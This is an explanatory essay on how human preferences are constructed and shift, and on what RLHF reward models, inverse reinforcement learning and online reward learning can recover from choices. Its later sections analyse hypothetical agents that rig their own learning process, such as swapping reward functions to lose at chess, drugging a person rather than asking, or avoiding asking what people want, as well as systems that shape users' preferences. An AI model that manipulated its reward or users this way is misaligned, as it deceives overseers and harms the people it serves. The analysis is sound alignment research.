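All of these theories assume that a person has a definite preference at any given time. Proponents of the theory of constructed preference question this assumption. They argue that people often work out what they prefer when somebody asks them, using whatever the situation suggests. According to Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences for things that are new to them.

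In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. The answers could lead to real purchases. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Although an arbitrary number influenced their prices, students still ranked similar products sensibly, with over 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

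The students may have had stable tastes but known too little about the products, and so treated the number as a hint. Later experiments therefore used an unpleasant noise, which people heard before they priced it. In one experiment, 132 people were split into three groups. The first was asked about hearing the noise again for 10 cents, the second was asked about 50 cents, and the third was not asked. They then stated the least they would accept for listening to it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

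A market did not remove the effect either. When people bid against each other to be paid for hearing the noise, the bids within each group converged, but the price they converged on depended on the figure the group had started with. In another experiment, people considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn, in either rising or falling order. Those who started at 90 cents and ended at 10 still asked for more at the end than those who saw the figures rise (63 cents against 45). If the figures had been information, the order should not have mattered.

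This makes information a poor explanation. Consumption capital is a poor one too, because a question about 50 cents doesn't teach people how to listen to a noise. The best remaining defence is that the anchor changed only how people translated annoyance into money. One of the noise experiments supports this, because the anchor had no effect on how people ranked the noise against other nuisances, such as missing a bus. But a final experiment found a similar effect without prices. People were asked a question that mentioned either one minute of noise or three, then chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. To avoid the drink, people asked about one minute would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise, and people asked about three minutes would put up with 162.

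These experiments suggest that people had no precise valuation to begin with. They took only minutes, so they don't show that anyone's taste changed permanently. The size of the effect is also in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tried the same manipulation on ordinary goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found only very weak anchoring.

If the effect is real even in part, it complicates inferring preferences from choices. A person who remembers her first answer and keeps later ones consistent with it will leave an orderly record, and a system could fit a utility function to that record very well. Ariely and colleagues conclude that markets which give people what they choose need not do what is best for them. The usual reply, which Jacobs calls the discovered preference hypothesis, is that people have stable preferences and discover them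 with enough practice and feedback. Jacobs points out that no experiment can refute this hypothesis unless its defenders say how much practice is enough.

### Judging whether the person is better off

The example of the woman with the restaurant habit shows how two accounts can match on behaviour but differ on welfare. Suppose she has spent 50 a month on restaurants for years, then raises the amount in three steps, getting used to each level before the next.

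| Restaurant spending | Satisfaction before the rise | In the month of the rise | Once she is used to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 55 | 1,250 | 1,350 | 1,237.5 |
| From 55 to 60 | 1,237.5 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| From 60 to 65 | 1,200 | 1,225 | 1,137.5 |

Each rise is an improvement when she makes it, and afterwards she doesn't want to go back, because returning to 50 would give her only 875 that month. If the formula for her satisfaction describes one fixed taste, with habit as a kind of harmful capital, she has ended up worse off, at 1,137.5 instead of 1,250. If her tastes have changed, those two figures come from different rankings, and we can't simply compare them to tell whether she is worse off.

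In 1971, von Weizsäcker proposed a measure of welfare for cases like this. He showed that, in simple cases, the demand a person settles into can look as if it came from a single fixed utility function, and he suggested judging the person's welfare by that function. The woman always settles at two-thirds of her budget, like someone with no habits who maximises $x^2y$. By that measure, 65 is better than 50. A system that fitted a fixed utility function to her settled choices would also rank 65 above 50 and recommend more restaurants, even if she was getting less out of every month.

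His later work on adaptive preferences relies on improvement paths. An improvement path is a sequence of steps, each of which the person prefers by the tastes she has when she takes it. Her preferences are adaptive if moving to an option never lowers it in her ranking relative to the others. An improvement path then can't lead back to where it began. Suppose she moves from A to B and then to C. Before the second move, she ranks C above B and B above A, so she ranks C above A. Moving to C can't reverse this ranking, so C can be called better than A without contradiction, even though her tastes changed along the way. If she always wanted what she didn't have, she would keep returning to options she had left, and this way of comparing them would not work.

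This is an achievement because it gives changing preferences a consistent direction. But the woman's three rises count as progress by this measure, and anyone who thinks she has merely built up an expensive habit will disagree. The result also depends on which steps are offered. A man who watches no videos might refuse three hours a day but accept one, then two once he is used to one, and then three. If he ends up preferring three hours to none, he is better off by this measure, even though he would have refused three hours at the start and somebody else may have chosen the steps.

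In other cases the measure ranks neither option as better, such as when a person prefers town life while living in town and country life while living in the country, and no acceptable steps connect the two. Jacobs describes the ethical problem as a conflict between the greater satisfaction that adaptation brings and the loss of autonomy that may come with it. Jon Elster warned in 1982 that people who adapt without noticing may resign themselves to whatever is easy to get. John Harsanyi was much less worried. He wrote in 1954 that a community has to decide how much to spend on satisfying people's wants and how much on changing them, as if both produced the same thing.

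## What a reward model can recover from human choices

A reward model for a conversational assistant is a function fitted to people's choices, like the one fitted to the restaurant habit. Fitting such a model and training the assistant on it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually turn people's picks between pairs of answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) set out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the model gives the probability that a person picks answer $y$ over answer $y'$ to a request $x$ as

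$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is the score of an answer. If two answers have the same score, people should pick each of them half the time. A difference of 1 predicts that they pick the better one 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%.

To fit the model, developers work backwards from the recorded choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. If people picked A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. In practice, a neural network computes the score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

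Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a request wouldn't change the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a score as an absolute utility. If a person came to enjoy every answer less by the same amount, her comparisons would stay the same, so a reward model couldn't detect the fall in her satisfaction.

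The formula also assumes that differences in score add up. If people pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, they should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they actually pick A over C only half the time, perhaps because they look for different things in different pairs, no set of scores can match all three rates. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 58%, 58% and 65%. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If developers collected ten times as many comparisons of A with C, the predicted rate for A over B would fall from 58% to 51%, even if people still chose at the same rates.

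Now suppose the formula fits perfectly. A woman compares short answers with detailed ones and picks the detailed answer 73% of the time in January and 88% of the time in April. The fitted difference rises from 1 to 2, but as with the cooking videos, this could have happened for several reasons.

She may not have changed. If the January figure came from 15 comparisons, and she picked the detailed answer in 11 of them, it was a rough estimate. Someone whose true rate was 88% would have about a 10% chance of picking it 11 times or fewer. Or her beliefs may have changed, because she read that detailed answers contain fewer mistakes. Or her preference may have changed, and she now enjoys detail for its own sake.

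She may also have become more consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general version of the formula, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. $U$ is the person's utility, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option, with $\beta = 0$ meaning that she picks at random. The fitted difference is $\beta$ times the difference in utility, so doubling either one moves the rate from 73% to 88%. Or she may have been tired in January. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state while she works systematically distort the labels, and that the distortion carries over into the trained system.

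More comparisons would help with the sampling error in January. They wouldn't separate the other explanations, since the fit uses only the rate.

### Inferring wants from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference from a series of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, while the inverse problem is to infer from somebody's behaviour which reward function she is pursuing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this with the economists' idea of revealed preference.

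Suppose a driver takes the coast road home every evening, although the motorway is ten minutes faster. If she knows both roads and always takes the one she likes best, the coast road must be worth at least ten extra minutes to her. If she has never heard of the motorway, her route doesn't show this. An algorithm therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how wants lead to actions. For several popular models, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exactly how much of the reward function stays ambiguous and which errors in the model do no serious damage. It concludes that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

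One might hope to learn the behavioural model from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if

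$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function at all belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants. Take a man who buys soup for lunch every day. These accounts all predict his purchases perfectly:

| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Soup more than anything else | He picks what he wants most |
| Soup less than anything else | He picks what he wants least |
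| Nothing in particular | He buys soup whatever he wants |
| Curry more than soup | He wrongly believes that the curry has run out |

Watching the person for longer doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

The first three accounts look odd as descriptions of a whole life, and scientists often deal with odd hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would help here, measuring an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that preferring simpler accounts makes the problem worse. Any account that fits the person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the odd accounts contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an account can be.

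A sensible account of what people want has to include more than is needed to predict their choices. In the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, students with high social security numbers offered more for a keyboard, wine and chocolates. A model could predict these offers without separating the influence of the number from that of the item, but a description of what a student wanted would have to separate them for each item.

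Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible one. They have a firmer result about reversing both what a person wants and how she decides in the best account of her. In the reversed account, she hates what she seemed to love and always chooses badly, but her behaviour is identical and the program is only slightly longer or shorter. This holds in any programming language that can express a double reversal briefly, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

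Inferring preferences from choices requires assumptions that don't come from the choices themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as deciding well. People must share some of them, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the possibility that someone buys a product because they hate it, but it can mistake a consistent error for a preference. Researchers can add biases that psychologists have measured, though they may miss some. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and attention, which restricts the kinds of mistake to expect.

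Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reasoning would show which of these opposite aims she has, if we could observe it and knew what each step meant.

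The result applies to preference change. Suppose a man starts buying expensive watches after a manipulative advertising campaign. He may now want watches and be choosing sensibly, or he may want what he always wanted and the campaign has overridden his judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations fit everything he does before and after the campaign. A platform that assumes he is rational will conclude that he really likes watches.

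### A system that affects its own evidence

Fitting one reward function to data from several months also assumes that preferences stayed the same. If the woman made 100 comparisons in January and 100 in April, a single fit would combine them into a rate of 80.5% and a difference of about 1.4, which wouldn't describe her preferences in either month. Adding a date to each comparison would make it possible to fit each month separately, but it wouldn't explain why her preferences changed.

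The system itself may be the reason. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, call this an observer effect, because a system that learns preferences often influences them. They apply the point to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. But behaviour also produces preferences, as in the example of the cooking videos. Franklin and colleagues think attempts to align AI with human preferences are futile if they ignore this.

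Even recording a preference can change it. Ashton and Franklin cite an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered people's answers to questions about their views. Many participants then adjusted their views to match the false record. A system that showed a user a mistaken profile of their preferences might similarly change those preferences to match the profile.

Ashton and Franklin conclude that it becomes impossible to know whether a system serves its users well or has changed them to like what it offers. That seems right if the only evidence is how well the system predicts or pleases its users. A company could learn more by withholding the system from a random group of users and observing how their choices develop without it.

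### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people behave more like the behavioural model, whereas most researchers respond to a poor model by improving it.

In one study, participants learned the scoring rules of a computer game about deliveries, then judged pairs of short paths. In a simplified version of the game, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one path takes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, scoring −1, while another takes three moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing, scoring −3. The first path has the higher total, which is what most RLHF methods assume people judge by. But the second reflects better decisions, because it brings the vehicle closer to the 50 points.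 A learning algorithm that assumes people judge by one standard when they use the other may infer the wrong reward function.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a chosen rule. They displayed the relevant figure next to each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were which path had better immediate outcomes and which reflected better decision-making. In one follow-up, people were trained in one game before judging another. A second follow-up tested new questions in a game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places.

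| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention / control) | Choices moved towards the rule? | Better learned reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | Sum of points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Figures displayed | Decision quality | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum of points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Decision quality | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Sum of points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
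| Training, then a new game | Decision quality | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Sum of points | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Decision quality | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Expected outcome | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Decision quality | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

For the last column, the researchers trained a policy on each learned reward function and checked how often it played almost perfectly by the real rules. They judged these results by comparing graphs, without a significance test. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to favour expected outcomes instead moved people significantly towards judging decision quality. So designers can influence answers by changing a question, but they can't always predict the direction of the change.

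Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed preferences without changing the underlying reward function. The design supports this, but partly because the experimenters supplied the reward function and participants had no reason to care about coins outside the game. People who judge immediate outcomes may be answering a different question, without any change in what they want. Training in the first game also affected judgements in a second game with different rewards, which suggests that people had learned a way of judging rather than a liking for anything in the first game.

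The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether similar training would change what people want when they have their own views about the answers they judge. Someone who spends months rewarding short, cautious answers at work might come to like them at home. One could test this by using a neutral question to ask her to choose answers for her own use, before the training and again well after it. The groups were also small, with 9 or 10 people each, and each person in the training experiment judged 50 pairs, so a few people with unusual habits could have influenced the results.

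Even so, the experiments show that people can make different choices while the reward function stays fixed. A reward model fitted to those choices would include the effect of the question in its estimate of what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they thought a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

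### Answers without preferences behind them

Some answers may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a view on the spot, as in the experiments on constructed preferences. Others have a stable view about something other than what the question was meant to measure. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

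Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings of AI conversations and prompts. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing those raters should not have moved the averages so far. But this doesn't establish which verdicts were right. Inconsistent raters may also have different values from the others, in which case removing them would exclude those values as well as reduce noise.

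Tests for a genuine preference include checking whether a person gives the same answer at different times and when the question is worded differently. These tests make sense for finding people who have no opinion, but a person who truly changes her mind between two sessions also gives different answers. A filter that demands stability over time could therefore discard the people whose preferences are changing. A developer could reduce this risk by repeating questions within a single session as well as months later.

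Ghafouri and colleagues don't want to abandon RLHF. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. They also accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even with a perfect reward model, it would remain an open question whether a system should maximise the model's score. If judges like flattery, for example, flattering answers will score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that aligning a system with a person means satisfying that person's preferences. Preferences change and depend on context. They can also be incomplete, because people don't always have a way to weigh one value against another, yet a reward function has to put everything on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept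 a single scale for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make those trade-offs, but not for an assistant that helps with all areas of life.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. A good assistant would do more than maximise its users' satisfaction, just as a good doctor does more than maximise her patients' satisfaction. If people agreed that a good assistant doesn't talk users out of their considered plans, it would be wrong for an assistant to soothe a user into giving up her diet, even if she ended up content.

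*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference satisfaction as the goal, but disputes the remedy. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often make societies work badly, and that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes first setting a minimum standard that no system may violate, then allowing disagreement beyond it. This protects against a bad agreement, but somebody has to choose the standard, and people who object to it will ask why their values count for less.

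Neither proposal removes the problem of inference, because developers would still have to learn what a good assistant does, or what the floor forbids, at least partly from human judgements. Those judgements also depend on the question, the rater's beliefs and the systems she already uses. If people grow used to assistants that agree with them, they may come to think that a good assistant agrees. But people can state a standard publicly, give reasons for it and notice when it changes, which is harder with a score inside a neural network.

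Much of the field has yet to take up this debate. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Their sample covers papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four well-known works, three of them on RLHF, so these practices are probably less common in the field as a whole.

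*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) still focuses on preferences but aims to control how they develop. It distinguishes four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All of them can change and can conflict. Because asking about a preference can alter it, the paper treats every measurement as an intervention. It argues that a system should influence these layers only in ways that keep them coherent, well informed and acceptable to the person on reflection. To apply this, a developer would need to know which layer a choice came from. When the woman picks more detailed answers in April, she may be following a passing mood or a new commitment to understanding things properly, and the 88% is the same in both cases.

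## When a learning process can be steered by the learner

Suppose the assistant whose answers the woman compares is better at detailed answers than short ones. If it keeps learning from her comparisons while it works for her, it will earn more reward once she prefers detail. A policy that moves her towards preferring detail may then earn more reward than one that only learns what she likes. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traced the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. This conflict gives an agent (a system that chooses actions) a reason to interfere with what it will learn.

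Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned this into an exact distinction between learning a reward function and choosing one. They study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it, whereas developers more often separate the two stages. An assistant trained this way can't affect comparisons that people have already made, but it may affect the ones they make for its next version.

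### Two conditions on learning

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the paper, uses a coin toss to show that a process that starts with a probability and updates it on evidence doesn't necessarily count as learning. An agent will look at a coin that has already been tossed, and will adopt one reward function if it shows heads and another if it shows tails. Before the agent looks, the chance of each is 50%. Looking will make it certain which side is up, but it can't expect that side to be heads. If it can also turn the coin over, it can make sure of heads and so choose its reward function.

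A history $h_n$ records everything the agent does and observes over $n$ steps. A learning process $\rho$ turns each complete history into probabilities for reward functions, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. An environment $\mu$ is one way the world might be, including how it would respond to each action. The prior $\xi$ gives the agent's initial probability for each environment.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment. There must be some rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, without reference to the agent's actions, such that

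$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The last factor is the agent's probability for each environment after seeing the evidence. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not which reward function is correct.

Unriggable is a weaker condition, which concerns only the expected result. After a complete history, the agent's average reward function is $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$, so an agent that gives two functions equal probability scores each outcome halfway between them. The process is unriggable if, at every earlier point $h_m$,

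$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the expected result towards one reward function by its choice of policy. Turning over the coin does this.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect future evidence to move its beliefs about the environment in a particular direction, and in an uninfluenceable process only those beliefs affect the reward function. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

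### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child deciding between two careers. The function $R_B$ rewards becoming a banker and $R_D$ rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so she gets 10 if she ends up with $R_B$ and 1 if she ends up with $R_D$. She asks one parent, and the answer determines which function she ends up with. Whether this counts as learning depends on what she believes about her parents.

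| What the child believes | Chance of $R_B$ if she asks her mother | Chance of $R_B$ if she asks her father | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are certain to agree, on either career with equal chance | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Their answers are independent, each career with equal chance | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | 100% | 0% | No | No |

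If the parents are certain to agree, the right career is fixed before the child asks. The rule $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to the world where both would say banker and $R_D$ to the world where both would say doctor. The child can learn which world she is in by asking either parent.

If the answers are independent, she can't improve her chance of hearing "banker" by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But no rule $\eta$ can describe it. In one possible world, her mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". If she asks her mother and hears "banker", she could be in this world or in the one where both would say "banker", and the process makes her certain of $R_B$. So $\eta$ must assign $R_B$ to both worlds. By the same reasoning, if she asks her father and hears "doctor", $\eta$ must assign $R_D$ to the first world, which contradicts assigning it $R_B$.

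In the last case she knows what each parent will say. She will ask her mother, because that brings her 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues say this isn't really learning, since she chooses her career by choosing whom to ask.

The case of independent answers is also fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* supposes that the child (a robot in this version) finds a parent's diary before asking. If the diary raised the chance that the mother would say banker from 50% to 80%, asking her would bring 8.2 on average and asking the father 5.5, so the process would become riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would change the child's expectations of both parents' answers equally.

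Something similar could happen when a system questions a person. Suppose the wording of a question affects her answer, but the system can't predict how. It then can't deliberately choose a wording that leads to the answer it would score best on. Once it has data from enough users to predict the effect, it can choose such a wording. So a learning process that seemed fair could become riggable simply because the system got better at predicting people.

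### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss determines its side. On heads, it plays White and its reward function gives 1 if White wins. On tails, it plays Black and its reward function gives 1 if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

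Each reward function has a one-half chance of coming up whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing White does best if White loses. Since it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one, the agent makes the swap. Unriggability constrains how often each reward function comes up, but doesn't ensure that it comes up in the situation where the designers wanted it.

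Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse that may seem to remove this problem. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a different set of environments, that gives the agent the same probability of each observation and the same average reward function after every complete history. For the independent parents, "Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable" describes a ghost that has an opinion about the robot's career. The ghost waits until the robot has picked a parent, then possesses that parent and answers. The robot still hears each answer half the time, but now there is a single fact for it to learn, the ghost's opinion.

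A ghost could do the same for the chess game. It would decide in advance which reward function the agent should have, then make the coin land so that the agent got that function whether or not it had made the swap. The process would be uninfluenceable, but the agent would still make the swap and lose on purpose, because the two processes have the same best policies. Showing that some set of environments makes a process uninfluenceable is therefore not enough unless we also believe in those environments.

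### Accepting a loss under every reward function

Unriggable processes do rule out one kind of mistake. In a variation on the earlier example, the child still knows that her mother will say banker and her father doctor, but asking her mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions.

| | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Function she ends up with | Her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
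| Asks her mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Asks her father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking her father is better under either reward function, but she asks her mother because she compares 9 under one function with 1 under the other. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. The best policy for a riggable process may also avoid it, but there is always some way to relabel the reward functions that would make the best policy do it, without changing the structure of the process.

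A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a version involving a person. An agent can give a man heroin or first ask whether he wants to try it. If it gives him the drug, it sees his look of ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, he says no, and it learns a reward function that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better by 2 points under both functions. But the agent scores each action with the function it would learn by taking that action, so giving scores 5, asking scores 1, and the agent gives him heroin without asking.

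### Learning what would have happened

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable using a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under other conditions. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write that function itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling it instead to maximise the function that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own function, but it would learn nothing from this about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

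Formally, one picks a default policy $\pi$ and asks what the original process would have learned in each environment if the agent had followed it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The resulting rule is the kind that the definition of uninfluenceable requires, because it depends on the environment and the chosen default but not on what the agent actually does.

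The researchers tested this in a simulated grid of 12 squares. A robot starts with money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south, its father one step to the west and its mother two steps to the east. Collecting the money earns 10 under $R_B$, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 under $R_D$, and each turn subtracts 0.1. If the robot asks nobody, the two functions stay equally likely. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual robot treats the answer she would give as correct. The researchers score both robots by that answer.

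| What the parents will say | What the standard robot does | Its score by its own learned function | Its true score | Counterfactual robot's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks its father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
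| Certain to agree | Asks its father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot already has enough information to predict its mother's answer, but $R_B$ becomes certain only when it hears the answer, so it wastes four turns going to ask her. In the second, asking would commit it to the less rewarding career, so it avoids asking. This is a simple model of a system that gains by not finding out what people want. When the parents' answers are independent, the robot asks its father because he is nearer than its mother, and half the time his answer differs from hers.

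A reader can calculate these scores by hand, so the experiment mainly shows that an ordinary training method finds the bad policies. The comparison also favours the counterfactual robot by design, because the researchers decided that the mother's answers were correct. If they had made walking to the father the default, his answers would have been correct.

The approach can also make mistakes hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it is running to be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, such as what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If people find a mistake later, the process may have no provision for correcting it.

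### What the fixed fact about a person could be

A system that learns about a person is uninfluenceable only if there is a fact about what she wants that stays the same whatever the system does. In the child's case, there is such a fact when her parents are certain to agree, but only because the example is set up that way.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system that suggests films to someone who is still learning which ones she likes. Her early choices are poor evidence of her taste, but the paper assumes that she already has a fixed reward function, which both she and the system are trying to discover. That seems reasonable for someone who has always hated the sight of blood but hasn't yet seen a horror film. It is less reasonable if people construct a preference when someone asks. According to research reviewed by Kanwal and Tran, making a choice is most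 likely to change a preference that was weak or uncertain. If so, the assumption of a fixed reward function fits best when people already have firm preferences, which is when they least need help deciding.

Being able to describe a person's answers in terms of fixed preferences is weak evidence that she has them. A defender of hidden tastes could correctly point out that, by the theorem, some fixed fact will always fit her answers as long as the system can't rig them. But the ghost is such a fact too, and nobody would conclude from it that the child had a calling all along.

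Another candidate is her state before the system acts. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post, starts from the idea that all uncertainty about the correct reward function should come from uncertainty about the initial state of the world. A person with no settled preference still has dispositions at that point. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, and a system could treat both responses as facts about them.

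Armstrong has explored a related idea, inferring someone's preferences from the answers they would give to brief hypothetical questions. Actually asking the questions would quickly make the answers unreliable. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019), an agent can ask one or two questions before a person's attitude to playing the violin changes and taints the later answers. A reader replied that the earlier answers might be the tainted ones. Another objection, in the discussion of *One step hypotheticals*, is that a question may force someone to make a choice that she then sticks to for consistency. Armstrong replied that nobody would actually ask most of the questions.

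This does supply facts that don't depend on the system's actions, but they won't all agree. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong expects such answers to contradict each other more than answers to ordinary questions do, though not to be random. Somebody has to decide how to combine them, and the person's dispositions don't settle that. If she would accept the treatment under one description and refuse it under the other, a rule that counts the first answer and a rule that counts the second are both uninfluenceable.

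An uninfluenceable process may also learn the wrong fact. "Learning and manipulating learning" describes an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If the agent picks a guard at random and believes him, it is learning properly in the formal sense, even though he may well be the liar. If it first works out which guard is truthful, the process becomes riggable, because an agent that would find death easier to provide can put off the question or force the guard to change his answer. The second method is more accurate if the agent carries it out honestly, but it is easier to manipulate.

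On the counterfactual reply, the fact to be learned is what she would have said if the system had never acted. This at least excludes the system's own influence, and it doesn't require her to have had a hidden preference. If she would have formed her view of jazz by listening to her brother's records, that view is the one to learn, but it may owe as much to his collection as to her. The answer also depends on the default, because she might have said one thing if the system had been switched off and another if it had asked one neutral question in the first week. Neither answer is more hers than the other. So the counterfactual can make learning uninfluenceable without settling what she wants.

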